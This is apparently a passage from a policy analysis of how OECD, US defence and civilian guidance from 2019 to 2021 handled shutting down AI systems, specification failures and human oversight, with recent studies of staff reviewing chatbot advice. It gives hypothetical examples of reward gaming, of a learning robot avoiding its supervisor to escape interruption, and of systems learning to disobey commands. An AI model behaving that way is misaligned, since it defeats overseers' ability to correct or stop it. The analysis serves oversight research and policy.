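The OECD released a draft of the primer on 1 August 2019. The OECD's *Call for Comments* (2019) asked readers, including people sceptical about AI in government, to point out gaps and inaccurate statements. More than 75 people and organisations sent about 1,500 comments over seven weeks, according to the OECD's *Report Launch*. The table shows what happened to the passages related to control.

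| Subject | Draft, August 2019 | Final text, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The fear about general AI | It could challenge people and "seek to replace them" | Its interests may not align with humanity's |
| Experts' views of general AI | Some doubt that anyone can build it | Many give even odds within about 45 years, others say perhaps never |
| Advice on general AI | None specific to it | Create strategies and study the potential risks |
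| Reinforcement learning | Rewards are hard to define | The same, with a warning about "inadequate strategies" |
| "No upper limit" to AI's intelligence | In quotation marks | In the authors' own voice |
| Section on the future | None | About six pages |
| Role of humans | A human in the loop in most or all cases | Almost word for word the same |

The draft by Berryhill and colleagues described a machine with ambitions, as in the movies. The final text is closer to what researchers were worried about, since a misaligned system doesn't need ambition to do harm and can do it simply by pursuing the goal it was given. The authors also removed a remark that current AI was closer to Siri than to the androids of the TV series *Westworld*, and they no longer called narrow AI the "more realistic and modest view". The passage improved over the consultation period, although the revision also added the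 dismissive words "supposed" and "belief".

It is unclear who asked for these changes. Berryhill and colleagues thank 19 people and two organisations for particularly noteworthy feedback. They include Roland Pihlakas and Stefan Torges, as well as Colin van Noordt, who co-wrote the European Commission survey that set general AI aside as futuristic. The acknowledgements don't include these three people's affiliations or what anyone proposed. The OECD said it had made many revisions in response to feedback, so a comment may well have prompted the new wording on misalignment. But the acknowledgements are not evidence that a particular person, or anyone who worked on AI safety, was responsible for it.

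### "No upper limit" and the Collingridge dilemma

Two members of the observatory, Piret Tõnurist and Alex Roberts, contributed significantly to the new section on the future. Its tone is very different from the first chapter's. Berryhill and colleagues now state as fact that "there is no upper limit to how smart AI can become". They conclude that many tasks AI cannot do well today will become feasible, and that governments need flexible strategies. They offer no evidence that AI has no upper limit, but steady improvement would be enough to support their conclusion.

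The primer goes further in a passage on what it calls non-human knowledge, which says AI is "not necessarily bound by human knowledge, expectations, traditions, norms, values or beliefs". Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero beat an earlier version, which had studied human games, by 100 games to none, and people have described some of the programs' moves as alien. The primer expects this kind of knowledge to open up possibilities that nobody has foreseen.

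An alien strategy is welcome in Go because the rules fully define winning, and a player who wins in a strange way has still won. Public policy has no rules that define success so completely. A system asked to shorten hospital waiting lists might remove patients from the list without treating them. A system that is not bound by human values could be misaligned in just the way the first chapter describes, but here the primer presents that independence mainly as an opportunity.

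To explain why governments should act early, the authors turn to the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology. It concerns the best time to change a technology:

1. At first, people can change the technology easily, but they know too little about its consequences to see what needs changing.
2. Once many people use it, the consequences become clear, but society has come to depend on the technology and can no longer change it easily.

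The primer cites an article by Mikhaylov, Esteve and Campion and gives two solutions. Society can learn more at an early stage or increase its control over how the technology develops.

The primer concludes that a government that waits becomes a "technology-taker", forced to accept the standards and tools that others have chosen. That is a real drawback of waiting. But the dilemma is also a reason for caution about adoption, because people grow more dependent on a technology as they use it. Suppose a benefits office introduces a scoring tool early to learn about it. By the time the tool's faults are clear, the office may have redesigned its forms around it and let its experienced caseworkers go. The office would learn much of the same from a small trial, with the old process still running beside it, and would not become dependent on the tool.

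The primer favours experiments, including sandboxes and testbeds, where people can try out a technology under limited conditions. It advises governments to keep their options open by avoiding long contracts that tie them to one supplier's technology, reviewing their strategies regularly and looking for early signs of change. It praises Luxembourg for planning to keep updating its AI strategy. This advice does not cover the loss of the people and skills that an agency would need to operate without AI. The OECD has continued to advise officials, as Global Government Forum's *OECD launches G7 toolkit for ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ AI* (2024) reports.

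The dilemma is also a strong reason to study misalignment early. If nobody knows whether general AI will arrive or what goals it would pursue, the best time to work out how to control it is while systems are still simple and few people depend on them. Doing so would follow the first chapter's advice on general AI. Yet the section on the future never mentions general AI or misalignment. Its main example is employment. The OECD estimated that 14 per cent of jobs in member countries were at high risk of automation and that the tasks in another 32 per cent would change radically.

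The two parts of the primer are consistent about timing, since general AI could be fictional now and arrive later, but not about how serious the risk is. Anyone who believes that AI's intelligence has no limit, and that human values may not bind it, has good reason to treat misalignment as more than a dilemma from popular media. The likely explanation is that the section on the future was added after the draft, with help from other contributors, and the first chapter was not revised to match.

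### The technical risks it teaches

Berryhill and colleagues are more practical in their chapter on how AI works, which ends with a list of risks. The three kinds of attack on the list come from a paper by Luxembourg's financial regulator.

- Overfitting: a model learns the accidents of its training data, so it does well in training and badly on new cases.
- Bias: the data leave out part of the population or reflect existing inequality. In 2009, for example, 96 per cent of participants in studies of the whole genome had European ancestry.
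- Data poisoning: someone manipulates the training data, perhaps by posting on social media to mislead a system that measures public opinion.
- Adversarial attack: someone probes a system, such as a spam filter, and designs messages that will get past it.
- Model stealing: someone reconstructs a model to obtain its predictions or sensitive information.
- Lack of explanation: a deep learning system produces results, but nobody understands how it reached them.

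The primer explains these dangers well. To show that a correlation may mean nothing, it gives the example of Maine's divorce rate, which once tracked margarine consumption almost perfectly. It also warns against trusting technology over experienced staff, citing Tesla's plan for a fully automated Model 3 assembly line. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, later admitted that so much automation had been a mistake.

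In most of these cases, a model gets the answer wrong or an outsider interferes with it. The American health software that used cost as a proxy for illness fits neither description, since it predicted cost accurately and nobody had attacked it. The passage on bias comes closest to that problem, because it asks governments to consider whether biased factors have influenced their data. An official who asked this about medical spending might have realised that some patients get less care than they need. However, the passage locates the fault in the data, and the hospital could have used much the same data to predict illness instead of cost.

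The primer's advice on measuring performance is more useful here. It says that developers have to decide which kinds of error matter most, and that technical staff should not make this decision alone because it has to reflect citizens' interests and values. This is good advice about specification, and it applies to simple models as much as to advanced ones.

The primer confuses false positives with false negatives. A false positive is a case that the model wrongly flags, and a false negative is one that it wrongly misses. The primer's example of a model that predicts whether someone will drive or take public transport describes both errors as the same mistake, in which the model predicts public transport and the person drives. The primer then counts false negatives among healthy patients, when a false negative is a sick patient whom the model has missed. An official who relied on these pages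 to decide whether to risk wrongly accusing claimants or missing fraud could easily choose the wrong error.

### The warning about rewards

The primer's clearest warning about wrong goals is in its pages on reinforcement learning. In the draft, Berryhill and colleagues wrote that defining rewards and penalties was "not a trivial task" and might require expert knowledge. In the final text, they added that people need to assess the results, because a system "may develop inadequate strategies despite complying with the initial constraints". A footnote links to AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's online list of specification-gaming examples, which are similar to the boat race.

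The warning gives civil servants a route to the research on specification failure, which the primer presents as a difficulty with existing systems. But the primer never connects the warning with its passage on misalignment some 40 pages earlier. An official could read both and reasonably assume that one was about an engineering problem and the other about a film plot. In both cases, however, the system pursues something other than what people want, and the main difference is how capable the system is.

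The primer's own example shows how easily a reward can go wrong. A company trains a self-driving car in a simulation and rewards it for driving further without a crash. A car that circled an empty car park forever would earn a large reward without taking anyone anywhere. The company would also have to reward progress towards a destination, and then check that reward for shortcuts too.

The primer undermines its warning when it discusses how to judge such systems. It suggests that one way to compare results is to track how much positive feedback a system receives over time and how quickly. By this measure, the car in the car park is a success. To catch the problem, a team needs a separate measure that the system was not trained to maximise, such as the number of passengers who reach their destination.

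This matters for government because the primer proposes using reinforcement learning to discover new policies. It cites researchers who used the technique to model how cautious firms evade tax, with the aim of designing better tax policy. A system that searches a simulated economy for the policy that raises the most revenue might find one that works only because the simulation is wrong, for instance because the simulated firms cannot move abroad. The primer's advice that people should assess the results is sound, but reviewers would need to know to look for this kind of error.

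### A human in the loop

The consultation changed little in the advice on human oversight. Berryhill and colleagues write that governments will want a human in the loop "in many, if not all, cases", especially when a system is new. They say the officials involved should know their precise role, understand the system's strengths and weaknesses well enough to spot anomalies, and be certain how much authority they have to decide, a point that many calls for oversight omit.

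The OECD primer reproduces a pyramid of human and machine interaction from the Future Society, a think tank, to help governments choose how closely people should be involved. The pyramid's creators designed it for armed conflict. Managers are supposed to place their own systems on it and judge whether that level of human involvement suits the costs, benefits and risks. The primer does not suggest what level would suit a parking fine or a child-protection case, whereas Canada's Directive ties the requirement for a human decision to a system's impact level.

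The passage also doesn't explain what officials should do once they spot an anomaly, and it gives no advice on overriding a system or shutting it down. Leslie had recommended both in the Turing Institute handbook, which the OECD authors knew, since they reprint the handbook's ethical values on the previous page. They seem to have used the handbook for its principles but not its engineering advice.

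The passage also does not mention automation bias. Elsewhere, the primer puts more emphasis on the risk that officials will trust AI too little. In a case study of CitizenLab, a Belgian company whose software sorts the public's suggestions into themes, one lesson is that civil servants must learn to interpret and "trust" the output. Officials need some trust in the software to use it at all, but those who learn to trust it may also stop checking it.

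The primer acknowledges that no set of controls removes all risk. Keeping a human in the loop raises costs, particularly when an agency uses a system on a large scale, and officials still need to understand why the system recommended a decision. Delay postpones the benefits and leaves in place human decisions that may be inaccurate or biased. The primer therefore advises governments to weigh strong controls against the value of experimenting. This is reasonable when an agency can correct its mistakes, as with a chatbot that gives a wrong opening time. It is much less reassuring when the possible mistake is losing the ability to correct the system, because the agency could not then use what it learned from the experiment.

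The draft uses the phrase "loss of control", but in a different sense. Berryhill and colleagues summarize ethical principles by Luciano Floridi, Josh Cowls and other researchers, which hold that people should always keep the power to decide which decisions to take. People may give up a decision when reasons such as efficacy outweigh "the loss of control over decision-making". This describes a choice to delegate, which people can reverse as long as they still have the means to take the decision back.

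In their advice on procurement, Berryhill and colleagues recommend that contracts give governments access to a supplier's source code, so that auditors can find out why a system made important decisions. An auditor who also had records of how the supplier trained the model could check what it was built to predict or maximise. The agency would still need a contract that let it suspend the system if the auditor found that it was built to predict or maximise the wrong thing.

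## US guidance of 2019 to 2021 on disengaging, monitoring and specifying systems

On 31 October 2019, the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the US defense secretary, recommended that the Pentagon build the ability to shut a system down into its AI. The OECD was then revising its primer, which gave civil servants no advice on doing this. Thirteen months after the board's proposal, a presidential order set a similar requirement for civilian agencies. Congress's auditors wrote practical questions for those agencies in 2021 but did not ask whether anyone could switch a system off.

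### The "governable" principle

Klare (2019) reports in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* that the Board was asked for ethical principles in 2018. It spent 15 months on them, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. It also held a classified session to test the principles against intelligence about how militaries might use AI.

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* sets out five principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to both combat and non-combat systems, such as software that finds targets and software that recommends promotions. A governable system fulfils its intended function, can detect and avoid unintended harm, and allows a person or an automatic mechanism to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. Disengaging a system usually means taking it off a task,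 as a driver does with cruise control, while deactivating it means switching it off.

The last part of the principle depends on a system's behaviour rather than on damage, so an operator who sees a drone circling the wrong village can act before it hurts someone.

The Department of Defense adopted the five principles in February 2020 and reworded this one. The table sets the two versions side by side.

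| | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Systems "should be designed" this way | The Department "will design" them this way |
| What a system must avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| How it stops | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| What justifies stopping it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

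Some of these changes strengthened the principle, since "will" is a commitment and "consequences" covers more than harm. The most important phrase the Department dropped was "human or automated". Some systems act in fractions of a second, and only another machine could stop them in time. The Department's wording still allows an automatic stop, but it no longer prompts designers to consider whether a person would be quick enough.

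Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers who wanted language appropriate for the department, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). His own summary, quoted in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, was that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" such systems. The differences were easy to miss, and more than a year later Congress's auditors gave the Board's wording as the department's definition.

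### What the Board thought could go wrong

The Defense Innovation Board explained its reasoning in a supporting document to its *AI Principles*. It expected AI systems to fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and did not think people could watch them all the time, because of the number of interactions, the time and the cost. It therefore asked designers to list the ways a system might fail, study the features that affect its safety, and build it so that people can isolate it or interrupt it safely.

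Interrupting a system safely can be difficult while it is still learning. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for every box it moves, and a supervisor stops it whenever it gets too close to a loading bay. The robot earns less when the supervisor is around, so it may learn to avoid the supervisor instead of the bay. The Board cited a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, which showed that reinforcement learning systems can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions, and a later paper that extended the result to several systems working together.

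The Board also wanted systems in high-risk, less mature uses to detect when they lack knowledge or are operating outside the conditions they were built for. Depending on the task, the system should then ask a human operator for guidance or halt. This instruction is much more useful to an engineer than the principle itself because it specifies what the system should detect and how it should respond. For example, a system trained to recognise vehicles in the desert could hand over to an analyst when the images show snow.

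However, the Board did not require a complete off switch. In a footnote, it wrote that the military might already use systems without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule for AI could constrain the department. It added that concerns about "AI systems learning and evolving to disobey commands are not unreasonable", and that it had worded the principle with both points in mind.

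The Board took loss of control seriously, whereas the OECD called misalignment a "supposed risk". But under the Board's compromise, an engineer could satisfy the principle with a switch that works only until launch, or one that a learning system might come to resist. The supporting document calls for safe interruption "where appropriate" but doesn't specify when it would be inappropriate. The comparison with older weapons is a weak reason for accepting a lower standard, because a missile's designers know when it can no longer be recalled and can plan for that. Nobody can plan in the same way around a system that has learned to ignore commands.

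### The order for civilian agencies

Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2020, set nine principles for AI in civilian government (Federal Register, 2020). Under the seventh principle, on monitoring, agencies must regularly test their systems against the principles. They should also maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" any application whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use or with the order.

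The order's opening section refers to the Defense Department's principles of February 2020, and two of the requirement's three verbs also appear in those principles. This is good evidence that the drafters borrowed the requirement from them, though the order also refers to the intelligence agencies' principles and gives no source for the phrase.

The order improves on the military version in two ways. First, "supersede" suggests that an agency should be able to replace or overrule a system, which matters for services that must continue, such as benefit payments. Second, the order makes outcomes a reason to stop a system, even if it behaves exactly as its designers planned. The health software that used cost as a proxy for illness behaved as planned, but the order would have given officials grounds to withdraw it because the patients it chose were a poor match for the programme's purpose.

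The order states that agencies "shall" ensure that they test their systems, but it uses the weaker "should" for maintaining mechanisms to stop them. It does not say who may use these mechanisms. Each agency had to name an official within 30 days to coordinate its work on the principles, but that role does not in itself include the authority to shut down another department's software at short notice.

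The order is more exact about systems that agencies were already running. It set a series of deadlines:

1. Within 60 days, the council of federal chief information officers had to explain how to compile an inventory of AI uses.
2. Within another 180 days, each agency had to complete its inventory and check existing systems for conflicts with the order.
3. Within another 120 days, it had to produce an approved plan to correct or retire each system that conflicted.
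4. Agencies then had to "strive" to carry out the plan within 180 days, as far as their existing resources allowed.

The process could take up to 540 days. An agency that found a system in breach of the order in the summer of 2021 could have retired it in May 2022 and still been on schedule. That is reasonable for replacing old software, but it does not protect people whom a faulty system is harming in the meantime. The drafters presumably expected agencies to use the separate disengagement mechanisms in an emergency, although they did not connect these to the timetable.

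The order excludes defence and national security systems, AI research, and AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. It creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a claimant could not use it to make an agency switch a system off.

### The auditors' questions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its own framework on 30 June 2021. Taka Ariga, GAO's chief data scientist, told AFCEA, an association for people who work in defence communications, that the framework took high-level aspirations "down to the practices, procedures and questions level" (*Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility*). Auditors needed that detail because they can't do much with a word like "governable", but can ask to see a document and interview the person who wrote it.

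GAO's auditors based *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) on a two-day forum with 23 experts, 34 interviews and a review of 68 publications. They included a practice if at least two independent sources called it important, and they also used their professional judgement. The report lists 31 practices, grouped under governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each practice comes with questions for the agency and a list of evidence for the auditor to collect.

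Several of these practices would help an agency stop a bad system:

- **Authority:** The agency should define who is responsible for the system and delegate authority. The auditor checks organisation charts and asks whether the structure allows "timely corrections".
- **Supervision:** The agency should choose how closely people supervise the system, with more supervision if an error could affect someone's rights. The auditor looks at how the agency has divided the workload between people and the system.
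- **Drift:** The agency should decide in advance how far the incoming data, or the relationship between data and predictions, may move from what the developers expected. Beyond that range, it may need to retrain the model.
- **Retirement:** The agency should have measures that tell it when to retire the system, and a procedure for doing so.

Setting a range for drift is the best idea here, because the agency has to choose its warning signal before anything goes wrong. If a fraud model normally flags 3 per cent of claims, for example, the agency might decide to investigate when the rate rises above 5 per cent. Without such a limit, staff can explain away each small increase until the model is flagging 10 per cent.

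None of GAO's audit questions covers whether an agency can switch a system off immediately. GAO says agencies should consider whether a system is still useful, and gives the example of a model trained on 2019 traffic data that was of little use during the pandemic. Its question about retirement procedures concerns systems that are "no longer needed". But a dangerous system may still be badly needed, which makes it hardest for people to turn off.

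The omission is odd, because the ability to deactivate a system seems to meet GAO's own test for inclusion. The Board and the executive order had both called for it, and GAO cited both. These two sources were arguably not independent, since the order borrowed from the Pentagon, but the Turing Institute handbook had separately recommended override and shutdown. A more likely reason for the omission is that auditors think in terms of plans, records and periodic review, and an emergency stop fits poorly with that approach.

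GAO's account of human supervision could also confuse readers. It reproduces three arrangements from a Singaporean framework. In one, with a human out of the loop, the system has full control and people cannot override it. GAO's example is Mayhem, which found and repaired software weaknesses without human help to win a 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency. An agency that used something like Mayhem could still comply with the executive order if it could turn the whole program off, even though nobody could overrule an individual repair. GAO does not explain this distinction, so an official might wrongly conclude that a system with no human override needs no off switch either. GAO says on its website that the framework will help ensure that "humans run the system—not the other way around", and a question about switching the system off would have served that aim well.

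### Who may stop a system, on what signal and how fast

The table compares the instructions in the four texts.

| | Who may stop it | On what signal | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | A person or an automatic mechanism | Unintended behaviour, or leaving its intended conditions | Not stated |
| Department of Defense principle, 2020 | Not stated | Unintended behaviour | Not stated |
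| Federal Register, Order 13960, 2020 | Not stated | Performance or outcomes inconsistent with intended use or the order | Not stated, apart from the timetable for existing systems |
| GAO, 2021 | Whoever has authority to correct it | Drift outside the agency's chosen range, or another fault | "Timely" |

A principle that covers thousands of systems can sensibly leave the details open, since a chatbot and a guided weapon need different rules and deadlines. But nobody told agencies to fill in the details themselves. It would have been enough to tell them to name, for each system, the person who may stop it, the signal that requires that person to act, and the deadline for acting.

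Without this, a mechanism may exist and go unused. For example, a model might begin to reject valid claims on a Friday evening. The analyst on duty notices but does not know whether she has the authority to stop it, and her manager wants to wait for evidence. By Monday, the model has refused several thousand people. The agency has still complied with the order, and an auditor six months later will find a complete record of what happened.

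Complaints from the public can signal a problem, but often slowly. GAO's experts recommended that auditors examine how agencies handle appeals against automated decisions. One said their organisation took five years to resolve disputes, and another reported a seven-year backlog. These organisations could have run a faulty system for years before appeals alone revealed a pattern.

### Systems that do the wrong thing correctly

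An off switch helps only if somebody notices that a system is pursuing the wrong goal. In its discussion of reliability, the Defense Innovation Board warned testers to watch for systems that settle on an undesirable solution or whose designers have misspecified the goal. It recommended specific, objective measures of performance, but a measure such as cost can be specific and objective and still be the wrong one.

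GAO gave specification failure more attention. Its framework for federal auditors described the health software case, including the choice of cost as a proxy, less than two years after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study. The framework also includes questions that could have exposed the fault. Auditors should ask how an agency justifies its chosen measures and whether they are consistent with the programme's goals. In a note on data reliability, GAO also asks whether data are "valid measures of the underlying concepts", which is nearly the same as asking whether cost was a valid measure of illness.

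GAO did not connect these pieces, though. It presented the case as an example of unintended consequences and racial bias, and its practice on choosing variables focuses on sensitive information and keeping models simple. The questions appear some 30 pages after the case, so an auditor would have to make the connection.

Tim Rudner and Helen Toner gave policymakers a clearer explanation in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (2021), a series of briefs for Georgetown's CSET. They divided safety into robustness, assurance and specification. A robust system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions. Assurance means that people can analyse and understand what a system is doing. Specification, which has its own brief in the series, means making a system's behaviour match its designers' intentions. The Board cited a 2018 post by DeepMind researchers with the same three words in its title, so it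 had access to this division but left it out of its principles.

The division is useful because each problem needs a different check. Testers can look for a lack of robustness by giving a system unusual inputs, but they have to check the target against the programme's purpose to find a specification failure.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, published its final report in March 2021. Its chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also chaired the Defense Innovation Board. The commission argued that leaders would not adopt unpredictable systems and operators would not use them, and it called for more federal research on secure and robust AI. This practical argument for safety research is probably effective with generals. But it works less well for specification failures, because a system with the wrong objective can pursue it predictably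 for years and still be popular with its users.

As quoted by GAO, the commission also wanted a way to review "the most sensitive/high-risk AI systems" thoroughly, and it called the shortage of skilled people the government's "most conspicuous AI deficit". Both points affect control, because an agency can act on unintended behaviour only if it has someone who can recognise it.

Congress evidently wanted this work to influence later guidance. A provision of the US Code, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the White House budget office to consider both the commission's recommended practices and the principles of Order 13960 when it writes guidance on AI for agencies, but does not require it to adopt them.

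### Did the idea come from weapons?

Military authors may have written about disengagement because they were used to thinking about weapons and unmanned vehicles, which can kill someone if they go wrong. Consultants picturing chatbots and password resets had less reason to think of it. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons gives this explanation some support, since it already described weapons that let human operators override them. The Board also worried about a "flash war", in which opposing systems react to each other so fast that a conflict escalates before people can intervene, and it specifically mentioned escalation in its wording of the principle.

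But experience with weapons also made the Board reluctant to demand a complete off switch, because some existing systems cannot be called back. The 2012 directive, moreover, did not deal with AI as such. By the Board's reading, it covered anti-radar drones from the 1980s that had no AI, and it did not require special approval for unarmed vessels such as the Navy's Sea Hunter, which could have AI. Most of the systems the Board was writing about fell outside the directive. The Board expected that most uses combining AI and autonomy would have nothing to do with lethal force, and it discussed an Idaho case in which a judge ruled in 2016 that the state's automated method of allocating disability benefits violated due process.

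The Board's sources suggest a different origin. On governability, it relied mainly on AI safety research, including the papers on interruption, and it also cited a talk by Eric Horvitz at the 2016 Pittsburgh workshop. Its military example of good practice was the Navy's nuclear reactors, which it said had run for more than five decades without an accident. It admired the culture of careful engineering behind them, and the White House council had turned to safety engineering for the same reason in 2016.

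Civilian authors who were not dealing with weapons had also reached the idea. Leslie recommended override and shutdown in June 2019, and the European expert group asked developers about a stop button the same year. The Board's military background probably made it more alert to escalation and to machines that act on their own, but the more convincing explanation for the requirement itself is that the Board, like Leslie, had read AI safety research and decided to use it.

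## Human oversight as the shared safeguard, and whether it works

Few of the documents from 2016 to 2021 told officials to make sure they could switch a system off, but most expected a person to check its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared that expectation with research on how people work with algorithms. He concluded that most people cannot do this checking, and that rules that depend on it make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

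### What 41 policies asked for

Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy, read academic articles and news stories about regulation, and looked up documents from the organisations that sell or run risk-assessment tools. He found 41 documents with official instructions or advice on human oversight. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were guidance from governments or bodies they had appointed. The other ten were manuals, policies and court rulings on two controversial uses of risk scores in the United States, in criminal justice and in child-protection screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

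He did not begin with fixed categories. He read each document for the principle it emphasised most and found three approaches.

| Approach | Documents | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person takes some part in important decisions, or the people affected gain extra rights | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Stressing discretion | 14 | Staff are free to depart from the algorithm's advice | Canada's Directive, with its rule on final human decisions |
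| Requiring "meaningful" input | 7 | A person's involvement is more than a token gesture | Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition |

The idea had spread widely, but the documents were not independent of one another. Eleven of the 20 in the largest group are the GDPR, its companion directive on law enforcement, or national laws implementing the GDPR. The organisations behind the American risk scores were also under public attack, which gave them a reason to stress that staff could overrule the scores.

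Seven documents, including the European expert group's guidelines, call for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely. Green found three requirements that recur in them. The reviewer must have the competence and authority to override the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's advice.

### What happens when people check

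The restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to criticise. An agency can avoid them by having a clerk approve whatever the system proposes. They also do not cover many of the most disputed tools, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision in those cases. Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but by then the decision may have harmed them, and many people will not know they can ask.

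Green cites a long line of research in which people use discretion badly, even though it looks like a better safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which participants read a pretrial case file, with or without a risk score, and made a decision. Green reports that an algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but that when people depart from the advice, they are usually wrong to do so.

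Police in London had to judge whether matches suggested by a live facial recognition system were correct. The researchers Fussey and Murray found that officers judged them correct at three times the actual rate, even though nobody had ordered them to accept the matches. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States.

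American judges have tended to depart from the advice. According to Green, judges in several places frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises a study which found that the racial gap in detention grew in Kentucky after judges began to see risk scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

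However, a judge who overrides a recommendation may be right, and this is hard to check because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, addressed this problem with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw a risk assessment and a recommendation at 948 bail hearings, but not at 943 others. Because the hearings were assigned at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well on release. If the judge releases fewer of those people in one group, the judge must be wrongly demanding cash bail from more of them. The researchers could therefore compare the judge's error rates with and without the tool, even though they could not measure either rate alone.

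The error rate was the same in both groups. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of hearings without the tool and about 25 per cent with it, and when they differed, the judge was usually more lenient. Following the recommendation every time would have produced more errors, mainly by requiring cash bail from more people who would not have offended. The overrides in Dane County therefore seem to have done more good than harm, contrary to Green's general finding. But the tool did not improve the judge's decisions, so the trial supports his doubts about adding algorithms to human decisions. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

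Green also doubts that "meaningful" oversight would do much better. In several studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. In another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. These findings cast doubt on the Turing Institute handbook's approach, which relied on training and on screens that explain each result.

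### The errors that Allegheny County's staff caught

The best evidence that staff can catch an algorithm's mistakes comes from Allegheny County's child-protection hotline, which used one of the tools in Green's survey. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a score from 1 to 20 for each report, based on predictions of whether the authorities would remove a child from home and whether someone would report the child again. If the removal score was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

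A fault then caused the software to miscalculate some inputs, often recording them as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen, using data on 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

- When workers saw a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they sent almost 60 per cent of cases for investigation. For other cases with the same displayed scores, the figure was around 30 per cent.
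- When the correct score would have made investigation the default, workers investigated at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.
- When the screen wrongly marked a case for default investigation, they still investigated 57 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for all cases marked this way.

The workers were thus much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers caught errors mainly because they could still hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were correct even when the software had misread them, and because they had learned the job before the score existed. The researchers could not test either explanation and asked whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

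Green cites the study as an exception to the general pattern, and it is an important one because trained staff were making real decisions. But the mistakes they caught were errors in calculation. The researchers judged decisions mainly against the score the model should have shown, so the results provide little evidence about whether staff could catch a model that predicted the wrong thing. One of this model's two targets was removal from home, the same doubtful proxy that appeared in the Turing Institute handbook.

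### Experiments with language models

Most of the research Green reviewed concerned scores and predictions. Staff now also review text from large language models, which can give wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

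| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The chatbot helped on average, but the caseworkers could not tell how accurate it was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut the caseworkers' accuracy from 75 per cent to about 30. They also rejected a lot of good advice. Someone who accepted every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96 per cent, 20 points more than the caseworkers.

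This strongly supports Green's first claim, since the participants were experienced and still made both kinds of mistake. But they were not the officials who approve or refuse applications, and they took the test without the manuals and search engines they would use at work. Use of the chatbot tended to fall during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles that accompanied the experiment, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

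In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, these officials write questions to both sides. Eight of them did this for past claims, with a language model drafting questions in alternate weeks. Six state reviewers then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

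All eight officials called the tool useful. But it saved an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference well within chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. The two officials who said it often helped them find new topics did write better questions with it, which narrowed the gap between them and their colleagues. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the trial could not show whether officials would catch them. It does show that an agency cannot rely on its staff's opinion to learn whether a tool works.

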